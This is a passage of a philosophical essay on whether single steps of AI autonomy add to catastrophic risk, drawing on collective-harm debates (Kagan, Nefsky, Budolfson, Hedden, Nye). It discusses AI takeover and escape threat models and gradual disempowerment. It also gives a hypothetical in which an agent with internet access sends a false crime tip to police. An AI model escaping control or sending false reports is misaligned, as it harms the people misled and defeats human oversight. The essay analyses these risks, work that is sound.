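But suppose it is indeterminate whether a step makes the world worse. Pummer is drawn to the view that this indeterminacy is a reason against taking the step. He imagines choosing between a procedure that would leave him exactly as well off and one after which it would be indeterminate whether he was just as well off or would suffer horribly for decades. He thinks he would have a reason to avoid the second. On a rival view, if it is indeterminate whether the step does harm, it is also indeterminate whether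 there is a reason against it. Even then, Pummer says, if neither of two acts has anything in its favour, we should choose the one that definitely has nothing against it.

Steps toward greater AI autonomy usually have something in their favour, and Pummer leaves open how heavily an indeterminate harm should weigh against it. In her 2016 summary, Nefsky raises a similar question about acts that have some chance of making a difference. She thinks the chance can be so small that, for all practical purposes, the act won't make a difference. Chappell calls this "rounding to zero" and considers it a fallacy, for the reason Parfit gave in his discussion of tiny chances.

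## Which AI catastrophes have a point of no return

People who write about AI catastrophe disagree about whether the ability to recover would be lost gradually, as it can be in a fish stock, or all at once, as when an engine with too little oil fails. The answer affects whether a single step of autonomy would set off the catastrophe, make it somewhat more likely or worse, or do neither.

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe. It can come long before anyone notices any harm.

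### The top of the ladder

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most sudden kind of catastrophe. Their thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, which would threaten humanity's survival. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, they imagine rival AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung but the top one brings five times as much money as the last: $10 billion, then $50 billion, $250 billion and $1.25 trillion. Nobody knows which rung is the top one, but if any company reaches it, "the ladder explodes and kills everyone".

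This is a triggering case with a single threshold. A company can't plan to stop just below the top rung, because it can identify that rung only by stepping on it. Suppose it thinks the ladder has between one and ten more rungs, with each number equally likely. The next rung has a 1 in 10 chance of being fatal. If the company survives it, nine possibilities remain, so the chance rises to 1 in 9 for the following rung, and then to 1 in 8. On these assumptions, the company should worry more after every safe rung. Survival would be reassuring only if it were evidence about the rungs above, as it would be if every rung carried the same unknown risk.

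If there were only one climber, every rung would have made a difference to the explosion, because the climber had to climb the lower rungs to reach the top. Likewise, when exactly 25 of Kagan's customers bought a chicken, all 25 made a difference. But the climber could have stopped after any of the lower rungs, so only the top rung is a point of no return.

The rungs most naturally stand for more and more capable systems, and the effect of giving one of those systems a new permission depends on what it can already do. If a system was able to take over but had no way to reach the outside world, giving it internet access could trigger the takeover. The same permission would make no difference to this catastrophe if the system was too weak to take over, or if it could have broken out of its closed environment anyway. On this account, a step can raise the probability of a takeover, but it can't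 bring about a small part of one.

The main objection is that AI has not developed in sudden leaps. In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that the book leaves some of its premises unexplained. Her main example, quoted in the reply *Contra Collier on IABIED*, is the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable. Collier says the book barely introduces this idea and never defends it, although neural networks have so far advanced continuously and predictably. She later admitted in a comment that she had overstated the book's assumption. She still thinks its story needs a radical break between the first artificial general intelligence and the systems before it.

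If she is right that there will be no such break, developers may get some warning, because weaker systems would try to escape human control and fail. But steady progress in an ability can still produce a sudden result. A prisoner who can jump a centimetre higher every week stays inside the wall until the week he clears it, and the guards have a warning only if they see him practising and understand why.

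Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, mentions other reasons to doubt the usual arguments for an AI takeover. Those arguments require an AI that wants power enough to risk an attempt and is capable enough to succeed. People might avoid building such an AI, or use other AI tools to resist it. These reasons lower the probability that some small step in autonomy is a point of no return, but they don't help anyone identify that step.

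### Losing influence without a decisive event

In the slow account, no AI system has to rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice help, but so does governments' need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, other states could come to depend less on their citizens too, and ignore them as easily.

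Competition pushes each institution to hand more decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to secure even food and shelter, and possibly lead to extinction.

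An autonomy step adds to this harm even if it doesn't trigger it. When a firm lets an agent choose suppliers without a manager's approval, one more decision no longer depends on a person. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss of influence could come from "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts" without any single transformative advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a risk in which no single agent causes a single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and makes sure people's needs are met.

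Yet Kulveit and colleagues also call the result effectively irreversible, which suggests a point of no return. They leave its location as a question for research. Their discussion of the security forces shows how it could pass unnoticed. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, and governments know it. With each unit a government automates, refusals become less likely to stop the government. At some stage a revolt would no longer have any real chance, but this could happen when nobody was planning one. There may be no exact boundary, as with the word "pain".

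The steps need not contribute equally, and some may even seem beneficial. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which AI takes over the remaining human tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task. Judging by wages, an observer would have concluded that the early steps were good for workers, which was true for a while, but those steps also brought the collapse closer.

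Other steps may not contribute to this catastrophe. An agent that checks a surgeon's dose calculations overnight but leaves the decision to the surgeon may give the surgeon more influence over the result. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers still need a way to distinguish this kind of help from displacement.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every effect makes the next one worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow, whereas in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes reverse it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

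Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect resistance to fail. Companies enriched by AI can lobby governments and influence public opinion, and governments can use AI to suppress protests early. Some remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend less on the labour market and more on the government. These mechanisms are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show that they would always defeat the opposition, so Jedlička is right that the outcome is less certain than it appears in the scenario.

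If his objection is right, a single step could also matter because of how people react to it. A step that angers enough people could slow the loss of human influence, and so reduce the danger even if its direct effect is to increase it. It could also set off a conflict. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives. He compares this with a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. So even when the technology advances in small steps, people may respond to one of them all at once.

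### Fragility and the last push

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones. In the second type, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have destroyed trust in public information, household devices are full of security holes, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation alone, and a healthier society might have survived the blackouts.

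In this story an autonomy step could be the trigger, for example by giving an agent the access it needs to attack a power grid. More often it would make society slightly less able to withstand a trigger that comes from elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst shock of the next decade is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 1,000, and that society can survive anything up to 990. The chance of collapse is

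10/1,000 = 1 per cent.

If a step lowers the limit from 990 to 989, the chance of collapse rises by a tenth of a percentage point, to 1.1 per cent. The step adds this risk even though it may have no visible effect for years. This is true even if the worst shock turns out to be 600, in which case the step will never affect whether society collapses.

By the same arithmetic, the size of the trigger is little evidence of what made the difference. A shock of 989.5 would have been survivable before the step, so the step made the difference too, even though people will blame the shock.

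Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, yet humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from the disruption, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent.

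The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions well enough to use the model. Kasirzadeh calls the complexity an advantage because it gives governments a reason to monitor how harms combine and watch for early warnings. This monitoring is sensible, but governments would need to know which readings are dangerous. She leaves setting thresholds to other work and says identifying early warning signals is still an open problem.

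Jedlička criticises her account, like Kulveit's, for having no feedback that could slow the process down. This is slightly unfair to her, because her diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, although the trend is still towards fragility.

### Harms that make each other worse

Bales develops a related account of what he calls a polycrisis. In this scenario, AI causes several different harms, and they interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the separate harms. The result causes or amounts to a catastrophe. He argues that this is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely.

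In his main mechanism, some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can fuel unrest and weaken the state. Repeated cyberattacks can use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes may not notice how bad things are for everyone else. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

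Interactions make it much harder to say how much one step added. Suppose that disinformation alone would do 10 units of harm and cyberattacks alone would also do 10, but together they do 50. Removing either one would reduce the total by 40, so each makes a difference of 40, and the two differences add up to 80, which is more than the total harm. No way of dividing the 50 into shares can establish what would have happened if a developer had held back. That depends on what other developers have already done, so a step that was nearly harmless last year could be very harmful if taken now.

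Bales considers three routes from this tangle of harms to catastrophe. A few people or states might gain lasting control over everyone else. Institutions might hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody could take them back, much as in the slow account. Or AI might seize power, which would be easier in a society that had already given it most of the important jobs and could no longer organise a defence. On this last route, a long series of additions prepares the way for a trigger. A step that only made it harder for people to agree on facts, and so looked irrelevant to a takeover, could have helped one succeed.

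The argument's weakness is that Bales deliberately focuses on how things get worse. He acknowledges that harms can also counteract each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents. An estimate of one step's effect would have to include these possibilities, and his account gives no way to tell how often they would occur. He also points out that people have some freedom in how they count harms. They could treat Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, though that would be neither natural nor useful. Developers have the same freedom in deciding what counts as one step.

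### What a single permission can do

None of these catastrophes has happened, so developers have to judge a permission by its smaller effects. Suppose a company lets an agent use the live internet during internal tests, and the agent submits a false crime tip through a real police form. The police discard the tip as spam, and the company finds out two months later.

In this example, one permission had a distinct, traceable effect. The agent also had to write something false and send it, but it could not have submitted the tip without access to the live internet, so removing that access would have been enough to prevent the harm. A developer therefore can't assume that every permission is too small to make a difference by itself.

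The company can still withdraw the permission after discovering the problem, so this step was not a point of no return. Withdrawing it doesn't undo what the agent has already sent, however. A false tip that lands in spam does little damage, but the damage from a more serious action might be impossible to repair two months later.

Incidents of this kind would be very weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Calculating even an error rate would require knowing how many times agents had used the internet without error, and how many errors nobody had found. Even then, the rate of false tips could not be used as the rate of takeovers. On the ladder account, the lower rungs can be perfectly safe or mildly troublesome without revealing anything about the top one. On the slow account, institutions can hand over their decisions without anything that looks like an incident.

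A clean record is weak evidence too. Suppose that an agent has completed a million runs without a catastrophe, and that every run carries the same independent risk. If that risk were 3 in a million, the chance of such a record would be

(1 − 0.000003)¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A record like that would be lucky but quite possible. At the same level of risk, another million runs would have about a 95 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Even this calculation assumes that the next million runs will be like the last million, which may not be true once the AI has a new permission.

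Developers can learn more about ordinary errors by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without a permission. They would have to count attempts as well as completed actions. An agent with no internet connection can't send a false tip, so zero false tips would show only that the connection was off. If the agent tried to get around restrictions just as often, its behaviour would not have improved.

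Small effects also take many runs to detect. Suppose a permission doubles the rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 runs to 2 in 1,000. A developer would need about 23,500 runs with the permission and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. With 1,000 of each, it would expect two errors with the permission and one without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer might then report that the permission had no measurable effect, so readers need to know how large an effect the test could have detected.

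Slow loss of human influence needs different measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Counting errors would miss this loss, because the owner of an agent that never made a mistake would probably let it make more of the decisions.

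## How much risk one step can carry

A developer can rarely measure how much one autonomy step adds to the probability of catastrophe. But an estimate of the risk from a whole series of steps constrains how much the individual steps can add, because their contributions must sum to the total. This holds even if nobody could notice the effect of one step.

### Adding up the increases

Let R(k) be the probability of catastrophe if a developer takes k steps and then stops. R(0) may be above zero, since other companies can cause a catastrophe too. Step k adds R(k) − R(k − 1). When we add up these increases over N steps, the terms in the middle cancel:

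[R(1) − R(0)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + … + [R(N) − R(N − 1)] = R(N) − R(0) = p.

If N steps add a total risk of p, the average increase is p/N. The increases can't all be below average, so at least one step adds p/N or more. Each increase is the difference in risk between stopping just after a step and stopping just before it. It doesn't measure the effect of skipping that step and still taking the later ones.

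For an invented example, let p be 10 per cent, let every step add the same amount, and let the catastrophe kill everyone in a world of 8 billion people. With 100 steps, each adds 0.1 percentage points, which comes to

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000 expected deaths.

With 1,000 steps, each adds 0.01 points, or 800,000 expected deaths. The total is 800 million either way.

In a 1971 passage that Budolfson quotes, the philosopher Allan Gibbard applied a sum like this to people who take more gas than they should when the supply may be under strain. The harm that n cheaters do together is the harm one does when nobody else cheats, plus the harm a second adds when one person already cheats, and so on. If the total is a calamity, at least one of those cheaters must have done harm.

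Chappell restated the argument in terms of probabilities in *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022). Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong had called it implausible that one more molecule of oil could lower an engine's chance of failure by 1 in 10²⁵. Chappell replied that if a large drop of oil, with 10²³ molecules, lowers that chance by at least 1 in 100, it is logically impossible for every molecule to lower it by less than 1 in 10²⁵. This argument needs only the probabilities, whereas his earlier post, *Emergence and Incremental Impact*, assumed a definite fact about whether the engine would have failed with each amount of oil.

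The steps may be very unequal. Ninety of the hundred might add nothing, but then the other ten must each add an average of one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. If 99 steps add 0.01 points each, the remaining one adds 9.01. So a company that accepts the 10 per cent total can correctly say that most of its steps are nearly harmless, but not that all of them are.

A step can also lower the risk. If the 40th release exposes a fault in the first 39 and the developer repairs it, R(40) might be 2 points lower than R(39). The other 99 steps must then add a total of 12 points.

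Good news alone doesn't have this effect. Imagine a company that puts its current risk at 5 per cent just before a release. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the release will go quietly, which would bring its estimate down to 4 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of an alarming incident, which would push it up to 14. Since

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5,

the company should expect the news to leave its estimate unchanged on average. Only what it does with the news can make anyone safer. Some of that benefit will also show up later in the series, because a lesson from step 40 might first help the developer when it takes step 60.

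### When the probabilities are vague

The argument is weaker if the probabilities aren't exact. Perhaps we can say only that 100 steps together add between 2 and 20 percentage points. The average step then adds between 0.02 and 0.2 points, or 1.6 million to 16 million expected deaths. That is still a lot, but it becomes harder to say anything about a particular step. One reasonable set of exact figures might put most of the risk on step 40 and another might put it on step 41, so nobody could truly say that either step adds much.

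In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye proposes that one definitely shouldn't do something if its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit on every acceptable way of making the probabilities exact. This rule can rule out a whole series of steps, but it might not rule out step 40 or step 41 individually, because each looks harmless on at least one of those ways.

Nye applies a similar rule to the Harmless Torturers and gets a firmer result. On any precise measure of the victim's pain, the increases over a thousand presses add up to the full difference between comfort and agony. If a torturer's press is equally likely to be any of the thousand, its expected harm to each victim is a thousandth of that difference. Because he does this to a thousand victims, his total expected harm is the same as if he had taken one person from comfort to agony by himself.

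This calculation relies on the torturer not knowing how many others will press. A developer that has itself taken 39 steps knows that its next step is the 40th. If it doesn't know where the danger lies, it can still average over the possibilities. But if the location of the danger is vague, and not just unknown, the developer can't use Nye's calculation.

### Richard's T-shirts

The average risk per step may be a poor guide to the risk of a developer's next step. Kagan's chicken buyer could use the average effect of a purchase because he had no idea how close the butcher was to reordering. Budolfson thinks real buyers usually know enough to put their own expected effect far below the average.

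In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the unsold shirts in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so crossing that threshold would cause 5,000 extra shirts. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run.

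The real chance is far smaller. Even if sales followed a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which allows for more variation than Richard has ever seen, there would be only about 1 chance in 80 billion that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt. The expected effect of a purchase would be

5,000 × 1/80,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000006 shirts.

Budolfson argues that ordinary supply chains contain buffers that work like Richard's spare shirts. Wholesalers sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, and when conditions get worse they may feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. Turning off the lights at home changes the local voltage by too little for the power company to measure. These buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. A single purchase then almost never changes how much is produced,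 just as a single vote almost never decides an election when one candidate has a dependable lead.

Hedden replies that buffers only move thresholds further apart, and that crossing one usually has a correspondingly larger effect. Budolfson denies that the effect grows enough, because a one-cent price change at the feedlot would hardly alter the number of cattle that ranchers raise. Hedden thinks this may be true for a year or so, but that over a longer period lower profits can keep new ranchers out and lead existing ones to switch to sheep.

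The customer in the T-shirt story also knows an unusual amount, because Budolfson stipulates how many shirts Richard sells and where his threshold is. A real shopper may know that buffers exist but can infer little from this about where the thresholds are, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could work that out. Chappell adds in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that Budolfson's argument requires demand to be stable or predictable. But anyone who is thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons has some reason to think that other people may soon do the same.

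The buffers would also have to be extremely effective for buying a chicken to be permissible. Hedden points out that if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying a chicken is wrong even if it causes only about a hundredth of a chicken to be raised. In the AI example with 100 steps, a step with a thousandth of the average risk would still carry 8,000 expected deaths.

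Budolfson is right that the average doesn't automatically apply to the next act, and Hedden concedes that proving it applies requires looking at the evidence. But autonomy steps differ from Richard's shirts in three ways.

Buffers can't reduce the average increase in risk per step, because p is the risk that remains after the developer has put its safeguards in place. If p is 10 per cent, evidence that the early steps add almost no risk is also evidence that the later ones add more.

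Richard's sales also reset to zero every month, whereas most autonomy steps stay in place and later steps build on them. A buffer protects well against fluctuations but not against a trend. If Richard's sales grew by 500 a month from 15,000, he would pass his threshold in the seventh month.

Finally, Richard chose his own threshold. Hedden grants that if a producer keeps demand well short of the threshold, a buyer has good reason to expect no effect. A developer could try the same by keeping a wide margin between what its agents can do and what would be dangerous. But it would need to know roughly where the danger begins, and a limit it sets for itself may be in the wrong place. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, Chappell also warns against saying that a system responds to large changes but not small ones, since enough small changes make a large one.

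### Harm per kilogram

Nye defends the average in the case of greenhouse gases, using a method from the philosopher Avram Hiller. The chance that an emission does harm is proportional to its size, and we know of nothing else that makes one emission more dangerous than another. So its expected harm is its share of the total. On one estimate, the average American emits 1,840 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, over a lifetime, and this costs one or two lives. A 40-kilometre Sunday drive emits 14.1 kilograms. Taking the lower figure and a life of 80 years, the expected harm of the drive is

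14.1/1,840,000 × 80 years ≈ 5.4 hours of life.

Nye thinks this clearly outweighs the pleasure of the drive, though not the need to get somebody to hospital.

Nye also considers Gesang's suggestion that it may be impossible for one small emission to make a difference. He thinks Gesang has shown at most that the climate is governed partly by chance, and that these chances may have no exact values. If a drive has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in a million chance of causing a flood that takes 80 years of life from each of 100 people, its expected harm is between 7 and 70 hours of life. Nye mistakenly gives these figures in days, but even 7 hours is more than the 5 hours he already counts as decisive.

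The method works for carbon dioxide because one kilogram is much like another, but autonomy steps have no comparable unit. Letting an agent move appointments in a calendar and letting it run a laboratory's equipment overnight could each count as one step. So p/N is a sensible first guess for an outsider who knows nothing about a step except that it belongs to the series. A developer knows much more, and that knowledge may just as easily put the step's risk above the average as below it.

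### Hedden's two corrections

Hedden defends most of Kagan's conclusions, but he thinks the standard argument makes two false claims. One is that expected value can show that the harmful act is wrong in every triggering case. Hedden imagines infinitely many people who each have a switch. Everyone spends eternity in heaven if only finitely many of them flip their switches, and in hell if infinitely many do. One flip can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no flip has any chance of making things worse. Adding up the increases doesn't help either, because there is no last step and no average. Developers will only take a finite number of steps, so this correction doesn't affect them.

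The other claim is that every collective problem is a triggering case. Hedden argues that if each outcome in a series were exactly as good as the one before, the last would be exactly as good as the first. But neighbouring outcomes might be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. For example, a job in philosophy may be on a par with a job in journalism. Adding $100 to the philosophy salary improves that job, but may still not make it better than the journalism job.

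He imagines a torture machine that works on this principle. As more people flip their switches, the pain gets stronger but alternates between throbbing and burning, and a slightly stronger burning pain is on a par with a slightly weaker throbbing one. The victim goes from almost no pain to agony, although no state is worse than the one before it.

Hedden still condemns the torturers, using a rule called Prospectism. We consider every complete ranking of the outcomes that agrees with the comparisons we are sure of. An act is permissible only if, on at least one of those rankings, no alternative has a higher expected value. By flipping, a torturer who has no idea how many others will flip swaps a small chance of the best outcome for an equal chance of the worst, which is a bad exchange on every ranking. But Hedden doesn't try to prove the rule. A rival principle from the philosopher Miriam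 Schoenfield would allow flipping, because it lets you choose either of two options if you are certain that neither will bring about more value than the other. Prospectism itself may allow flipping if the torturer knows more about what the others will do.

Exact probabilities of the same catastrophe can't be on a par, because one number must be larger than, smaller than or equal to another. So this correction doesn't affect the sum of increases when the danger is extinction. It matters more when people lose influence gradually. An AI system that gives patients quicker advice but slightly less say in their treatment might leave them neither better off, worse off, nor exactly as well off as before. A thousand such changes could leave them clearly worse off, even though nobody could point to a single change that made them so.

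### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Even if the average is a fair guide, Nefsky thinks expected harm gives the wrong answers about individual acts. She gives the example of two drivers. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, drives her SUV to the grocery store down the street, and takes it along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and usually walks, cycles or takes public transport. Once in a while she drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods to hike.

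Nefsky stipulates that one of Green's drives causes the same emissions and gives the same pleasure as one of Lavish's, so the two drives have the same expected value. If the chance of harm is so small that the pleasure outweighs it, Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday. If the expected harm outweighs the pleasure, Green acts wrongly by driving to the woods. Nefsky finds both verdicts implausible.

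A defender of expected harm could say that Lavish is much worse because she drives so often. Nefsky answers that Green would still be acting wrongly each time, and that nobody should believe this. Judging whole lifestyles doesn't help either. On the usual theory, Lavish's pattern of driving can't be wrong unless at least some of her drives are, and any of those could match one of Green's. Nefsky concludes that we should look for a duty to keep our emissions low enough over time, which would allow an occasional hike.

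Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, think that the strength of a reason should be proportional to the expected benefit, but they treat wrongness separately. They adopt Alastair Norcross's view that whether an act is wrong also depends on the context, including whether people should blame someone for it. Green may have more reason to stay at home than to drive, without deserving any blame for going. They add that Nefsky herself, in 2017, distinguished what a person has most moral reason to do from what morality requires. The distinction makes the example much weaker, because expected harm can count against Green's drive without making it wrong.

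Chappell is answering an earlier argument of Nefsky's, which resembles the first half of the dilemma. In a 2019 survey article, Nefsky imagined a thousand torturers with a single victim. Each torturer increases the victim's pain by a fifth of a barely perceptible amount and gets a nice back massage for taking part. Every torturer seems to do more good than harm, so the theory of expected harm would approve of them all. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* points out that this depends on how long the pain lasts, since even a tiny increase could outweigh a massage if it went on for decades.

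More importantly, Chappell thinks the example has nothing to do with acts being too small. If a thousand massages outweigh one person's agony, the difficulty is whether many small pleasures can ever justify something so terrible for one victim. If they don't outweigh it, the torturers can't all be doing more good than harm, because then their combined good would exceed their combined harm. Likewise, if the benefits of a thousand steps of AI autonomy don't justify their total risk, at least one step isn't worth its own risk.

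### When the harm is everyone's death

The first half of Nefsky's dilemma, that the chance is too small to condemn anything, is much harder to maintain when the harm is extinction. With 1,000 equal steps and a total added risk of 1 in a million, each step still carries

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8 expected deaths.

For the average step to carry less than one expected death, the total risk would have to be below 1 in 8 million. Someone who thinks the risk is that low can still call each step harmless, but anyone who puts it at 1 per cent, or even 0.01 per cent, cannot call the average step harmless.

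If the total risk is 10 per cent, even a step with a ten-thousandth of the average step's risk carries 80 expected deaths. These figures might seem to imply that a developer should never let an agent do anything new just to save people a little time.

But Nefsky objected that it is unfittingly demanding to forbid an act that has almost no chance of doing harm. She accepts that morality could forbid even a pleasant drive if it had a fairly high chance of making a substantial difference. A 0.01 per cent chance isn't high, but the harm here would be 8 billion deaths, far more than a hiking trip could cause. We can infer little about a risk of that size from the feeling that Green is innocent.

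Autonomy steps also vary in ways that Nefsky's two drives don't. Some may add no risk at all, and some may reduce it. The benefits vary too. A step that would save 100,000 lives through faster medical research could outweigh an added risk of up to

100,000/8,000,000,000 = 0.00125 percentage points,

counting only people alive today. So the theory doesn't condemn every step, though the developer may be unable to estimate the risk precisely enough to make the comparison.

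### Very small probabilities

Some people suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong whenever a tiny probability of an enormous harm decides what we should do. They often mention Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. If the reward is large enough, the expected value favours handing over the wallet, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise.

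Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", shares some of the suspicion of arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. A chance of 1 in 10²⁰ of gaining 10⁴⁰ of something has the same expected value as a certain gain of 10²⁰, but few people would treat the two alike. Yet he thinks a risk of 1 in a million is far too large to raise this problem, because people act on such risks all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than 1 flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse for them, and nobody thinks that foolish. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to destroy human life, although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century.

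Voters may act on much smaller chances. Nye considers a Wyoming voter with about a 1 in 30 billion chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate's climate policy would save 326 million lives, that vote would save about 0.011 lives in expectation, or more than 300 days of one person's life. The estimate of lives saved is open to dispute, but the small probability alone doesn't make the vote pointless.

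Parfit (1981) used the example of the nuclear engineer to argue that ignoring small risks, as people do in daily life, makes sense only when little is at stake. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) likewise argues that such a chance may be the most important consideration in a decision, even if the safer option will probably turn out worse.

Regulators call a risk de minimis if it is small enough to ignore. If a developer set a fixed cut-off for such risks, what fell below it would depend on how the developer divided up its decisions. If a 10 per cent risk is spread evenly over 100,001 steps, each step adds slightly less than 1 in a million. A developer with a cut-off of 1 in a million would therefore ignore every step and accept the whole 10 per cent. Each ignored step would have an expected harm of about 8,000 deaths.

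Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a cut-off for ignoring small risks either requires people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or is unusable by people with limited time and information. For example, a machine might spin a wheel with two million numbers and kill its victim by a slightly different method for each number. Each method has a 1 in 2 million chance of being used, so someone who applied a cut-off of 1 in a million to each method separately would conclude that the victim was safe.

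Applying the cut-off to the total risk avoids that mistake, but it requires people to know about every part of the total before they can ignore any of it. Stefánsson and Lundgren maintain in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) that problems arise whether one applies the principle locally or globally. Two critics, Aven and Seif, had defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. They have a point, since nobody can investigate everything. But a rule for saving time gives a reason to stop studying a step, not evidence that the step is safe.

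Lewis also noticed the problem of slicing. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. A person who did this every day would run a much larger risk, and if everyone did it, many more pedestrians would die. He suggests taking a risk seriously if it reaches 1 in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. By that standard, a 10 per cent risk remains serious however many steps a developer divides it into.

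A total risk of 1 in 10²⁰ would be different, because it would be tiny under any reasonable way of dividing it up. Perhaps decision theory needs another rule for risks that small. But nobody knows enough about AI to support such a figure, and the chance of an error in the calculation would be far greater than 1 in 10²⁰.

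## Whether the harm would have happened anyway

A developer can admit that its next step is dangerous and still say that holding back would achieve nothing, because a rival would take the same step a month later. If that is true, the step makes no difference, even if it is the one that crosses the threshold. This is the pre-emption argument, one of the three grounds for calling a step harmless. Adding up the increases in risk over a series of steps doesn't answer it, because if rivals would have caused the catastrophe anyway, all of one developer's steps together may add very little risk.

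### A job that somebody will take

Venkatesh argues that pre-emption remains a problem even if tiny effects always count. The weapons job offered to George the chemist is a trigger, because the research goes ahead if anybody takes it. But another chemist is certain to take the job if George refuses, so accepting it doesn't make the research any more likely and has an expected harm of zero.

Real chemists can't be sure that someone else would take the job. Venkatesh grants that if the other chemist might refuse too, George's acceptance seems to do some expected harm. But the other chemist might do more dangerous research than George would, and George may need the salary more. These possibilities could offset the expected harm.

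Doubt about the rival matters a great deal when the stakes are high. Suppose that a step carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a rival is 95 per cent likely to take it if this developer doesn't. By taking it first, the developer adds

0.05 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 4,000,000 expected deaths.

That is a twentieth of the 80 million it would add if it had no rivals. The figure would fall below one death only if the chance that the rival would hold back were less than 1 in 80 million, and nobody knows a competitor well enough to be that sure it would go ahead.

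Pre-emption can also be partial. Venkatesh gives two ways other people's emissions might replace the ones you avoid. People may eventually burn all the fossil fuel they can extract, including any you leave unused. Or a government may cap emissions and let firms trade permits, so that another firm buys the permit you didn't need. Neither mechanism fully offsets your cut, because some fuel may stay in the ground and not all emissions need permits. Venkatesh concludes that cutting your emissions by a tonne probably cuts the total by less than a tonne. Similarly, if a developer refused to let its agents work overnight, some customers would move to a rival that allowed it. If they took 80 of every 100 overnight runs with them, the refusal would still prevent 20.

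A developer makes a poor excuse if it says that its own next step would have crossed the threshold if this one hadn't, because it can decide not to take that step either. Similarly, a torturer who turns the switch at noon can't defend himself by saying that he would otherwise have turned it at one o'clock.

### What a delay is worth

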